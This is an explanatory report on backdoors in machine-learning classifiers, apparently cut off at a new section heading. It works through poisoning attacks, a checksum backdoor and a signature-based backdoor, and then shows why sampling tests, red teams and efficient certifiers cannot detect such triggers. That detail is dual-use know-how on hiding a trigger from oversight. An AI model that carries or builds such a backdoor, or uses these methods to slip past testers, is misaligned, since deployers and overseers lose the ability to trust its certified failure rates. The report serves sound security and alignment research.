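# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the certification of low failure rates

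## What is an undetectable backdoor, and what does testing by sampling certify?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret backdoor key change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Cryptographers formalized this idea in 2022. It matters to anyone who receives a model from someone else and needs to certify that the model rarely fails.

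*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before accepting the classifier, the bank tests it on applications that were not used in training, and it does well. But Snoogle may have built in a way to get any application approved with a tiny change, for instance to the lowest-order digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

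### What a run of clean tests establishes

A failure rate is the probability that a model errs on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so the same model can have different failure rates on different distributions. For example, a loan classifier may err on one in ten thousand ordinary applications and on every application that Snoogle's customers have edited. The test distribution is the one the tester draws inputs from. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use, including any sent by the holder of a backdoor key.

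Suppose the bank draws N applications independently from its test distribution and the classifier handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate on that distribution is p, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, the bank can rule out every p for which that probability is below 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This bound is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical statisticians have long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when they were reporting complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. By the exact counts in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the bank needs 299 applications without an error for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%.

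The bound requires independent draws, a correct answer to compare each output with, and a test distribution that matches the one the bank wants to make a claim about. It requires no assumption about how the model works, so it holds even for a classifier that a malicious trainer designed, provided the trainer fixed the classifier before the bank drew its cases.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), by an employee of the security company APIsec, applies the same statistics to safety tests of language models. For example, a clean run, meaning one with no failures, on the 520 harmful prompts in the public AdvBench set bounds the failure rate below about 0.57% by the formula above. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that a clean run on 100,000 independent prompts at least halves the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2 only if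 p exceeds about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur also lists a separate condition, that the test inputs represent the deployment inputs, which a larger N does not help to meet.

### Backdoors before the formal definition

Machine-learning researchers were familiar with the bank's position. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described a user who sends a network architecture and training data to an outside trainer, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. A malicious trainer poisons the training data by adding examples that carry a chosen mark, the trigger, and a false label. The network learns to respond to the mark as well as to perform its ordinary task. In one experiment, a detector of US street signs misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. A yellow Post-it note was enough as a trigger. Accuracy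 on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, and a validation set without stickers cannot expose such a trigger.

Detectors followed quickly. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) showed that poisoned examples tend to leave a statistical trace in the internal representations a network learns, and used it to remove many, often all, of those examples from the training data. The paper remarked that an undetectable attack would have to eliminate this trace. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) largely did so. That paper ran the spectral test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search specified and the test set to flag 135 images. The test flagged no poisoned images for most of the pairs of classes tried, though it flagged almost half of them for one pair.

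Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, gave the final results of a programme that a US intelligence research agency announced in 2019. They report that working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect trojans (their word for backdoors), that statistical analysis of weights is much less effective on large models, and that nobody can yet remove a trojan with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance.

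Each round of this contest shows only whether a particular detector catches a particular attack. An attack that beats every published detector may fall to the next one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game and attribute it to a lack of definitions, because earlier authors spoke of undetectable backdoors colloquially, without specifying which tests a backdoor had to survive. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, coauthor Vinod Vaikuntanathan compared the situation to cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people were starting to build systems that worked but had no general theory of why they were secure.

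Backdoors were also a known problem within cryptography. In 1997 Young and Yung formalised the idea that a designer can use cryptography to hide a backdoor in a cryptographic system. The best-known case is Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted. Its specification contains fixed constants, and whoever chose them could know a secret relation between them that makes the generator's output predictable. Inspecting the constants does not reveal whether anyone knows that secret. Researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, and the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 greatly increased concern about standardised systems.

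### A backdoor as two algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training algorithm. It receives samples from a data distribution D and a security parameter n, a number that sets how hard the backdoor should be to find. It returns a classifier h′ and a backdoor key bk. Activate receives an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a triggered input x′. For a classifier with the two outputs −1 and +1, the pair must satisfy two conditions for every x in a stated set S of inputs:

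- ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, where x′ = Activate(x; bk)
- h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The number γ limits how far Activate may move the input, measured by a chosen distance such as the number of coordinates that change. Without this limit the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because replacing a poor applicant's file with a millionaire's also changes the decision. For a model that outputs a score between −1 and +1, the key holder picks −1 or +1 as the target, and Activate must bring the score within β of it. In the bank's case, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, keeps bk, and sells the use of Activate.

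A triggered input resembles an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a classifier err. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples that nobody planted, and anyone who searches well enough can exploit them. A planted backdoor gives its owner a secret and reliable way to change outputs, and it can work with smaller alterations. For inputs with d coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that naturally occurring adversarial perturbations have size about √d, while their backdoor uses perturbations of size about d^ε for some small ε above zero.

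### Undetectable compared with what

The definition of undetectability compares two procedures, Backdoor and an honest training algorithm called Train. Both make random choices, so each produces a distribution over classifiers. A tester receives a classifier from one of them and tries to tell which procedure produced it. The tester's advantage is the difference between its probability of answering "backdoored" when the classifier came from Backdoor and when it came from Train. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, every efficient tester has at most a negligible advantage.

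An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. A quantity is negligible if it is smaller than one over any polynomial once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. An efficient algorithm can make only polynomially many attempts, so if each has a negligible chance of success, the overall chance is also negligible. Even with n = 128, a tester who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang, each with probability 2^(−128) of success, would have had about one chance in a trillion of succeeding even once. Cryptographers call two families of distributions computationally indistinguishable when no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

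Undetectability is therefore a property of a procedure, and only relative to a stated Train. A user who ordered a plain neural network and received one with an extra block of code-checking circuitry would have grounds for suspicion, unless honest models contained the same circuitry. Goldwasser and colleagues use this point to separate their work from that of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose malicious models are obfuscated programs, deliberately scrambled so that nobody can follow them. Natural training does not produce such programs, so the models are not undetectable in this sense. A different difficulty arises with large pre-trained models, because nobody can write down the distribution that honest weights should follow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the networks in the 2022 paper's strongest results, by contrast, draw weights from a known random distribution,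 which gives a detector a natural null hypothesis.

In any construction, if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must do so too, because otherwise one could distinguish the two by measuring accuracy. By the same reasoning, the inputs on which the backdoor acts must have vanishing probability under D, so the bank's held-out sample will practically never contain one.

### What the tester may see

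The strength of an undetectability guarantee also depends on the tester's access to the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three levels. With statistic access, the tester learns only averages over D of quantities computed from the model's prediction and the true label, such as the error rate. The backdoor counts as undetectable at this level if it shifts no average in an agreed class by more than a small tolerance ε. A bank that only measures accuracy on held-out applications has little more access than this.

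With black-box access, the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs, choosing each input based on earlier outputs. For instance, the bank could change the last digits of refused applications and resubmit them. With white-box access, the tester receives a full description of the model, including its architecture and every weight, and is limited only by computing time. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since a tester who has the weights can run the model on any input. In this report, both terms describe the tester's access, although much of the literature on attacks uses them for the attacker's access.

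Quanta Magazine matches the last two grades to two reasons companies outsource training. A company without machine-learning expertise hands over its data, lets the trainer choose the network, and tests the network it gets back. A company with the expertise but not the computing power specifies the architecture and training procedure, and examines the weights it receives.

All of this concerns testers with limited computing time. With unlimited time, the best advantage a tester can reach from a single sample equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two distributions can be far apart and still be computationally indistinguishable. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into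 256 can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so its total variation distance from true randomness is almost 1, but if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell its output from truly random strings. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is close to 0. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a construction that meets this much stronger standard.

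### One-way functions and signatures

Computational undetectability depends on the existence of problems that no efficient algorithm can solve. The most basic such assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography would be insecure without them.

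Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function, using three algorithms. Gen produces a private signing key and a public verification key. Sign uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Verify uses the public key to accept or reject a message and its purported signature. Goldwasser and colleagues need the strong form of security, in which a forger who has the public key and can obtain signatures on many messages of their choosing still has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair.

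Anyone can therefore recognise a valid signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Random data will almost never contain one. Goldwasser and colleagues used signatures as the trigger for their first backdoor.

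## How can a trigger be hidden from every efficient black-box test?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography before presenting their signature-based one. In both, the trainer takes an ordinary classifier h and adds a check and a switch. The check reads the input and almost always fails, and the switch then outputs h's answer. When the check succeeds, the switch instead outputs an answer that the key holder has written into the input. The trainer can add these parts to any classifier without retraining it or having its training data.

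### The checksum backdoor

Suppose an input x consists of d real numbers x_1, …, x_d, its coordinates. The trainer divides the coordinates into n groups of roughly equal size and picks a secret string v of n random bits, v_1, …, v_n. Each coordinate contributes one bit, which is 1 if the coordinate is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if an odd number of its bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write p_i(x) for the parity of group i, and p(x) for the string of all n parities. The trainer also picks one coordinate, x_out, to carry the desired answer. The backdoored classifier h′ works as follows:

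- if p(x) = v, then h′(x) is the sign of x_out
- otherwise, h′(x) = h(x)

A toy case with three groups of two coordinates is small enough to work by hand. The secret is v = (0, 0, 1), x_out is the sixth coordinate, and a positive output means that the bank approves the loan.

| Group | Secret bit | Original values | Bits | Parity | Triggered values | Bits | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
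| 1 | 0 | 0.4, −1.2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5, −2.0 | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5, 2.0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The original input has parities (1, 0, 1). The parity of group 1 does not match the secret, so the check fails and h′ returns the output of h. Suppose that output is a refusal of the loan. The key holder first makes the sixth coordinate positive, which selects approval but changes the parity of group 3 so that it no longer matches. The key holder then flips the sign of the fifth coordinate to restore that parity and the sign of the second to correct group 1. All three parities now match the secret, so h′ outputs approval.

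The same procedure works for any input and any number of groups, as long as each group has at least two coordinates. The key holder flips the sign of x_out if necessary, then the sign of at most one coordinate per group, so at most n + 1 coordinates change sign and none changes in absolute value. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with attacks that change a single coordinate by an enormous amount. They suggest an n such as 2,048, with d much larger, so that the altered coordinates are a small share of the input.

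### How likely is a tester to hit the trigger?

With three groups, the backdoor is easy to find because there are only eight possible parity strings. A tester who knows the groups can submit one input for each string, and one of those inputs will pass the check. Each additional group doubles the number of strings.

A single input chosen without knowledge of v passes the check with probability 2^(−n), because each of the n secret bits matches with probability one half. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this case. A short argument extends it to a tester who makes q queries, choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

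Imagine first that the tester is querying the original classifier h, and write down the q inputs it submits. The secret v plays no part in h, so this list does not depend on v. Now let the same tester, making the same random choices, query h′ instead. Until some query passes the check, every answer is the one h would have given, so the tester keeps following the same list. It can hit the trigger only if some input on the list has parity string v. The q inputs have at most q different parity strings, and v is equally likely to be any of the 2^n possible strings. Therefore:

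Pr[the tester hits the trigger] ≤ q / 2^n

A tester that never hits the trigger gets the same answers from h′ as it would from h, so its advantage in telling them apart is also at most q/2^n. For 10^30 queries, this bound is about three in a billion when n = 128 and below 10^(−47) when n = 256.

This argument needs no cryptographic assumption, because it limits only the number of queries the tester makes, not the computing time between them. The tester may even know the design of the backdoor, the division into groups and every weight of h. As long as v is random and unknown, a failed query rules out only one parity string. Choosing each query based on earlier results does not help, because an input that matches 127 of the 128 secret bits is handled the same way as one that matches none.

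The bound does not apply to a tester who can see the code of h′, which contains v, or who obtains triggered inputs. A tester who knows the groups can recover v by computing the parities of a single triggered input. Without knowing the groups, a tester who has enough triggered inputs can use linear algebra to recover the n parity equations they all satisfy.

### Keeping the secret out of the code

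A standard cryptographic technique keeps v out of the code. Computer systems use the same technique to avoid storing passwords. The system stores the output of a one-way function applied to the password. When a user logs in, the system applies the function to what they type and compares the outputs. A thief who steals the stored value still has to reverse the function to learn the password.

Goldwasser and colleagues go straight from the checksum to signatures, but the password technique is a useful step between them. The trainer picks a one-way function f, computes t = f(v), and writes t into the classifier instead of v. The check now succeeds if f(p(x)) = t. If f maps no two strings to the same output, the backdoor acts on exactly the same inputs as before. A reader of the code sees the groups, f and t, but needs a string that f maps to t to construct a triggered input. Because f is one-way,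 no efficient algorithm finds such a string except with negligible probability.

Unlike the q/2^n bound, this protection depends on an unproved assumption. A reader with unlimited computing time could apply f to all 2^n strings without querying the model. The backdoor also still uses one secret, v, for all inputs. If Snoogle sells a triggered application to a customer who has the code, the customer can compute the application's parities, learn v, and sell triggered applications too.

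### The signature backdoor

Digital signatures solve this problem because the valid signature is different for every message. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as a string of d bits with three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, has the length of a signature, n bits. The part y is a single bit that carries the desired output, and w is everything else. The trainer runs Gen to obtain a private signing key sk and a public verification key vk, and builds this classifier:

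- h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts
- h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

Here (−1)^y is +1 when y = 0 and −1 when y = 1. The classifier contains vk but not the backdoor key sk. To trigger the backdoor on an input, Activate keeps w, sets y to the bit for the desired output, computes σ = Sign(sk, (w, y)), and returns (w, y, σ). At most n + 1 bits change, so the Euclidean distance between the original and returned inputs is at most √(n + 1). Because h′ outputs exactly the value the key holder chose, the construction also works for models that output a score, with an error β of zero.

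Ordinary inputs have arbitrary data where a signature would go. The signature check rejects this data, and h uses it as it always did.

The input must have room for the signature. A 512-bit signature written in decimal takes 155 digits, far more than the spare low-order digits in the five fields of Snoogle's loan form. The scheme would need a longer application, perhaps one with scanned documents attached. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the key holder could store y and σ in the lowest-order bits of 513 of them, changing each by at most one level of brightness. For inputs made of real numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest encoding each bit of the signature in the sign of a coordinate, or the whole signature in one coordinate.

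Their proof of black-box undetectability is a reduction: it converts any successful tester into a forger of signatures. Suppose an efficient tester distinguishes h′ from h with advantage ε. The two classifiers give the same output on every input without a valid signature, so the tester must submit an input with a valid signature with probability at least ε. A forger who has only the verification key can exploit this in four steps:

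1. Train an honest classifier h.
2. Build h′ from h and the verification key.
3. Run the tester, answering its queries with h′ and applying Verify to each one.
4. Output the first message and signature that Verify accepts.

The forger runs in polynomial time without the signing key and succeeds with probability at least ε. If the signature scheme is secure, ε must be negligible. So if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind.

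### Why triggered inputs do not give the backdoor away

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone who lacks the key make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two people, such as a customer of Snoogle and an outsider. Both have the full description of h′. The customer can also get triggered versions of polynomially many inputs from Activate, choosing each input after seeing the earlier results. Each person tries to produce two inputs within distance γ of each other that h′ classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy the customer could use, the outsider has an efficient strategy whose probability of success is at most negligibly lower.

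The definition has to be comparative because h may have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can look for. It also requires that Activate did not supply the altered input in the customer's pair. Otherwise the customer could pair a purchased input with a nearby input that h′ classifies differently and present the pair as a discovery.

Non-replicability follows from unforgeability. If the customer produces a new input with a valid signature, they have produced a message-signature pair that the signer never issued, which is a forgery. The proof needs strong unforgeability because the customer might keep a purchased message (w, y) and find a second valid signature on it. That would also be a new triggered input, and weaker definitions of security allow it.

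So except with negligible probability, anything new that the customer finds is an ordinary adversarial example without a valid signature. The outsider can find such examples without buying anything. They generate their own key pair, put the verification key into a copy of h′, and run the customer's strategy on the copy, signing every requested input themselves. The resulting adversarial example also works on the real h′, because the copy and the original differ only on signed inputs.

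In the bank's case, a customer who buys one edited application can submit it as often as they like. But the signature covers w and y, so changing the name or the leading digits of the amount invalidates it, and the customer has to go back to Snoogle. An investigator who has the code and intercepts a triggered application can confirm the backdoor by running Verify on it, but cannot trigger the backdoor on any other application.

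### Why smarter searches fail too

Testers rarely rely on random sampling alone. They also vary inputs that came close to failing, follow gradients, or use a red team, a group of people or programs that deliberately tries to make the model misbehave. None of these methods makes a tester more likely to trigger the signature backdoor, because the reduction turns any efficient method of finding a triggered input, however it chooses inputs, into an efficient method of forging signatures.

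The reduction also covers a tester who has the code of h′. The forger in the proof builds h′ without the signing key, so it could give the tester the full description of h′ instead of just answering queries. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which h and h′ differ, even given a complete description of h′.

Gradient search repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most increases some measure of error, so it needs that measure to respond to small changes. The verification part of h′ outputs "reject" on every input the search visits, and it would do so even for a string that differs from a valid signature in one bit. The search can therefore follow only the gradient of h, which leads to the ordinary adversarial examples of h rather than to the trigger. This constant output also lets most natural versions of the backdoor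 survive fine-tuning by gradient descent. A tester with the code could replace the yes-or-no steps of the verification with smooth approximations and search those instead, but a successful search would break the signature scheme.

Red-teaming still finds real faults. If h gives wrong answers on unusual applications, h′ gives the same wrong answers, and the bank can have them corrected. But the number of faults a red team finds is not evidence for or against a backdoor, since h and h′ would produce the same results.

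Before this work, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) had used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier. In the basic scheme, every genuine input arrives with a signature, and the classifier refuses to label an input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature, which an efficient attacker cannot produce. An attacker with unlimited computing time can find one by exhaustive search, so adversarial examples still exist. In the full construction, each input has its own verification key, protected by an error-correcting code so that a small alteration cannot replace it with a key of the attacker's choosing.

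Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If the input distribution can be sampled efficiently, and attackers with unlimited computing power find adversarial examples noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, then some problems have solutions that are easy to check but, on average, hard to find.

### The odds for a real signature scheme

These theorems describe what happens as n grows, so it helps to work out the odds for a scheme in actual use. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify Ed25519, whose signatures are 512 bits long. A signature consists of two halves of 256 bits. The first half encodes a point R on a particular elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together. The second half encodes a whole number S between 0 and L − 1, where L is a prime slightly larger than 2^252. To verify a signature, one computes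 a number k by hashing R, the public key A and the message, and then checks the equation

8S·B = 8R + 8k·A

where B is a fixed point on the curve. For a given message and public key, each choice of R determines k and hence the right-hand side, and exactly one value of S then satisfies the equation. The curve has 8L points, or about 2^255, so about 2^255 of the 2^512 possible strings are valid signatures. The share is 2^(−257), or about 4 × 10^(−78).

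A tester who submits 10^30 inputs with random strings in the signature position therefore has a chance of about 4 × 10^(−48) of hitting the trigger even once. At a billion queries a second, this test would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe. A tester who knew the format could submit only strings that encode a point and a number below L, which would raise the chance by a factor of 32, to about 10^(−46). The standard, as quoted by Khovratovich (2020) in *RFC Errata*, also allows a stricter check without the factors of 8. With that check, only about 2^252 strings are valid, and the chance for random strings falls to about 5 × 10^(−49).

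These figures are for guessing, but someone who finds the verification key in the code can attack the mathematics of the scheme instead, which is much faster. Josefsson and Liusvaara rate Ed25519 at around the 128-bit security level, which means the best known attack takes roughly 2^128 steps, or 3 × 10^38. That is still far more than anyone can compute, and 10^30 steps would be about three billionths of the work. But this estimate holds only if nobody discovers a better attack, and Josefsson and Liusvaara note that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break the scheme. A trainer worried about quantum computers could use signatures based on lattice problems, which cryptographers believe such computers cannot solve efficiently.

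### The verification circuit is visible

The construction protects the trigger from someone who reads the code, but it does not conceal that a trigger exists. An inspector who finds a signature-verification block wired to a switch that can override the rest of the network knows that the model has a backdoor. They can also disable the backdoor without finding any triggered input, by disconnecting the switch so that h always decides. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) attaches a separate verification circuit of this kind to an image classifier.

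Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that inspection may reveal the backdoor and describe ways to make the verification block less conspicuous. Any Boolean circuit whose gates each take a small number of inputs can be rewritten as a neural network of the same depth. A signature can also include a transcript of its own verification, so the network only has to make many small checks in parallel and confirm that all succeed. The block then needs only a fixed number of layers, however deep the original network is, and four are enough with certain lattice-based signatures.

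They expect such a network to look more like a naturally trained one, but could not prove that it is undetectable to a tester who has the weights. Even indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the scrambled versions of any two equivalent programs of equal size computationally indistinguishable, is too weak to guarantee white-box undetectability, because undetectability is defined by comparing h′ with the output of natural training. In 2022 they left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

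## If no test finds the trigger, is the failure rate low?

Suppose the bank has black-box access to Snoogle's classifier, tests it heavily and finds no errors. A certificate of a low failure rate could then make any of three claims:

- **Test claim:** the failure rate on the test distribution is low.
- **Robustness claim:** no failing input lies within a stated distance of an ordinary one.
- **Deployment claim:** the failure rate on the deployment distribution is low.

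For the signature backdoor, the test claim is true and the robustness claim is false. The deployment claim depends on what the key holder does.

### Three claims about one classifier

The test claim follows from the security of the signature scheme. If someone without the signing key can efficiently sample a distribution, the probability ε that a draw from it contains a valid signature must be negligible, because otherwise sampling would be a way to forge signatures. On all other draws h′ gives the same output as h, so the failure rates of the two classifiers on this distribution differ by at most ε. If the honest classifier errs on one ordinary application in ten thousand, the backdoored one does too, up to a difference far too small to measure. The same is true of any stress test the bank designs, even if it has the code of h′. It is not true of applications collected after Snoogle starts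 selling its service, because some of them were produced using the key.

The robustness claim fails for every input. Activate changes at most n + 1 bits of an application and obtains whichever decision the key holder wants. If the right decision is a refusal and the edit does not alter that, the edited application is a failing input close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues express robustness as a robust loss:

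r(h) = E[ max over Δ in B of ℓ(h(X + Δ), Y) ]

Here X is a random input and Y its correct label, B is the set of permitted alterations, and ℓ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If no alterations are permitted, the robust loss is the ordinary failure rate. An ideally robust classifier has a robust loss of 0. Its backdoored version has a robust loss of 1 if B includes the alterations that Activate makes, although the two classifiers have practically the same ordinary failure rate. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. They point out that the problem affects any robust training method for which such a backdoor exists, including methods not yet invented.

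For the deployment claim, let λ be the share of deployed inputs that someone made with the key, f the fraction of those inputs on which the model errs, and p the failure rate on the rest. Then:

deployment failure rate = (1 − λ)·p + λ·f

Ten million clean tests bound p at about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. Suppose one deployed application in a thousand comes from a Snoogle customer whom the bank should refuse. Then λ = 1/1,000 and f = 1, so the classifier fails on at least one application in a thousand, more than 3,000 times the bound. Over a million applications, the bank would expect at most 0.3 errors but get at least a thousand. The bound on p is still correct, and another ten billion clean tests would tighten it without reducing the number of errors.

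Snoogle chooses λ. If it sells no guaranteed approvals for five years, the deployment claim is true for those five years. The bank can check past decisions by drawing a random sample of deployed applications and working out the right answer for each. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a sample of about 3,000 would contain at least one error with 95% probability. But the result applies only to the period sampled, and Snoogle may start selling afterwards. Snoogle also chooses which applications to edit. People who pay for a guaranteed approval are likely to want large loans, but a failure rate counts every error equally, regardless of loan size.

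### A limit on every efficient certifier

A certifier is a procedure that examines a model and accepts or rejects the claim that the model is free of a given kind of failure. Suppose an efficient certifier gets no proof or other help from the trainer. Let c be the probability that it accepts a model from the honest algorithm Train, and s the probability that it accepts one from Backdoor. A useful certifier would have c close to 1 and s close to 0.

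Such a certifier is also a tester. Read "accept" as the answer "honest" and "reject" as the answer "backdoored", and its advantage in telling the two procedures apart is |c − s|. If the backdoor is undetectable, every efficient tester has at most a negligible advantage, so:

c ≤ s + negl(n)

where negl(n) is a negligible amount. A certifier that accepts 99% of honest models therefore accepts practically 99% of backdoored ones. If a regulator demands that at most 1% of backdoored models pass, practically no more than 1% of honest models can pass either. Combining several tools does not help, because fifty efficient tests and a rule for weighing their results make up one efficient certifier.

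The test claim is true of both honest and backdoored models, so a certifier can correctly accept both despite the inequality. The robustness claim is false for every backdoored model, so s is the rate at which a certifier of robustness wrongly accepts such models. The same weights can satisfy the deployment claim one year and violate it the next. Examining the model could confirm that claim only by establishing that no trigger exists, which the inequality rules out for an efficient certifier working alone.

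The signature backdoor is undetectable with black-box access, so the inequality covers certifiers that only submit inputs and read outputs, but an inspector who reads the code can find the verification block. If a backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access, the same derivation also covers certifiers that read every weight.

Suppose an efficient certifier accepts at least 90% of the models that Train produces, and accepts models from any backdooring procedure at most 10% of the time. The gap of at least 0.8 is not negligible, so no backdoor can be undetectable with respect to Train at the certifier's level of access. Even a gap of 1/n² would be enough. In general, if an efficient certifier usually accepts a training method's outputs and is sound, meaning that it rarely accepts a backdoored model whoever built it, then nobody can undetectably backdoor that training method.

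Linear classifiers give a simple example. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The Euclidean distance from an input x to the nearest input with the opposite output is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w is the list of weights. With weights 3 and 4 and a total of 10, for instance, the distance is 10/5 = 2. Suppose honest training produces linear classifiers for which this distance exceeds γ on 99% of ordinary applications. A backdoor that acts on every ordinary application, and moves it by at most γ, needs the distance to be at most γ on all of them. The certifier rejects any model that is not linear, draws one ordinary application, and accepts if the distance exceeds γ. It accepts honest models with probability 0.99 and backdoored ones with probability 0, so no backdoor of this size and coverage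 can be undetectable to someone who has the weights.

This calculation works because the form of the model makes the nearest failing input easy to find. Nobody has an equally simple formula for large neural networks. That alone does not show that someone can backdoor them undetectably, since there may be a certifier that nobody has found.

### Ordinary rare failures

Sampling also has limits when nobody has planted anything, but they are less severe. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers a model that fails at random in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose it passes N tests and then handles M inputs in deployment, all drawn independently from the same distribution. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

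M / (N + M + 1)

After ten million clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure in a million deployed inputs is about 9%. After a hundred million, it is about 1%. Hubinger concludes that a tester is fairly safe if deployment involves far fewer inputs than testing, but adds that this condition is hard to meet.

Random failure is also a poor strategy for a malicious trainer. Suppose Snoogle builds a classifier that fails at a random rate p and hopes that it will pass all N tests and then fail at least once in M uses. The probability of this is

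(1 − p)^N · (1 − (1 − p)^M)

and it is highest when (1 − p)^M = N/(N + M). With ten million tests and a million uses, the best Snoogle can do is about 3.5%. A classifier with the signature backdoor is as likely to pass as an honest one and then fails whenever Snoogle chooses. The random strategy does badly because the tests and the deployed inputs come from the same distribution. The backdoor avoids this by making the failure depend on something that only deployed inputs contain.

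Testers can also try to sample inputs that are more likely to cause failures. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the general problem of estimating how likely a language model is to output a particular word or word fragment on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The naive method draws inputs from that distribution and counts how often the output appears. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the output is more common, and weights each draw to correct for the change.

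For example, suppose a loan classifier errs on all applicants over 90 with no income, who submit one in a million applications. With ordinary sampling, the bank needs about three million applications for a 95% chance of seeing one error. If it suspects this group and draws half its tests from it, ten tests have a more than 99.9% chance of revealing an error. Each draw from the group gets a weight of two in a million, its true frequency divided by its frequency in the tests, so the weighted average still gives the failure rate of one in a million.

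Nobody can aim at the signature backdoor in this way without the key, because sampling triggered inputs would mean forging signatures.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, tries instead to estimate the probability of a failure without ever seeing one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which an AI system's action counts as catastrophic only if it scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose the high score in each direction comes from a different feature inside the network, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the 20 features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), and billions of samples would almost certainly contain no such case. The answer depends heavily on independence, because the probability is 1/100 if a single cause activates all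 20 features together. In the centre's experiments up to that point, these methods had not outperformed baselines that used importance sampling.

Even a perfect estimator would not settle the bank's question if it used the test distribution, because triggered inputs have negligible probability there. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of research, suggests finding a distribution in which the trigger can occur, however rarely, and estimating its probability there. For a backdoor based on Ed25519 signatures, this could be a distribution of applications with random strings in the signature position. The check accepts such a string with probability of about 2^(−257), which can be calculated by counting points on a curve, without finding a signature. An estimator that could distinguish this probability from zero would expose the trigger, but it would need access to the verification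 circuit and a way to use its mathematics.

### When the tester cannot draw fresh inputs

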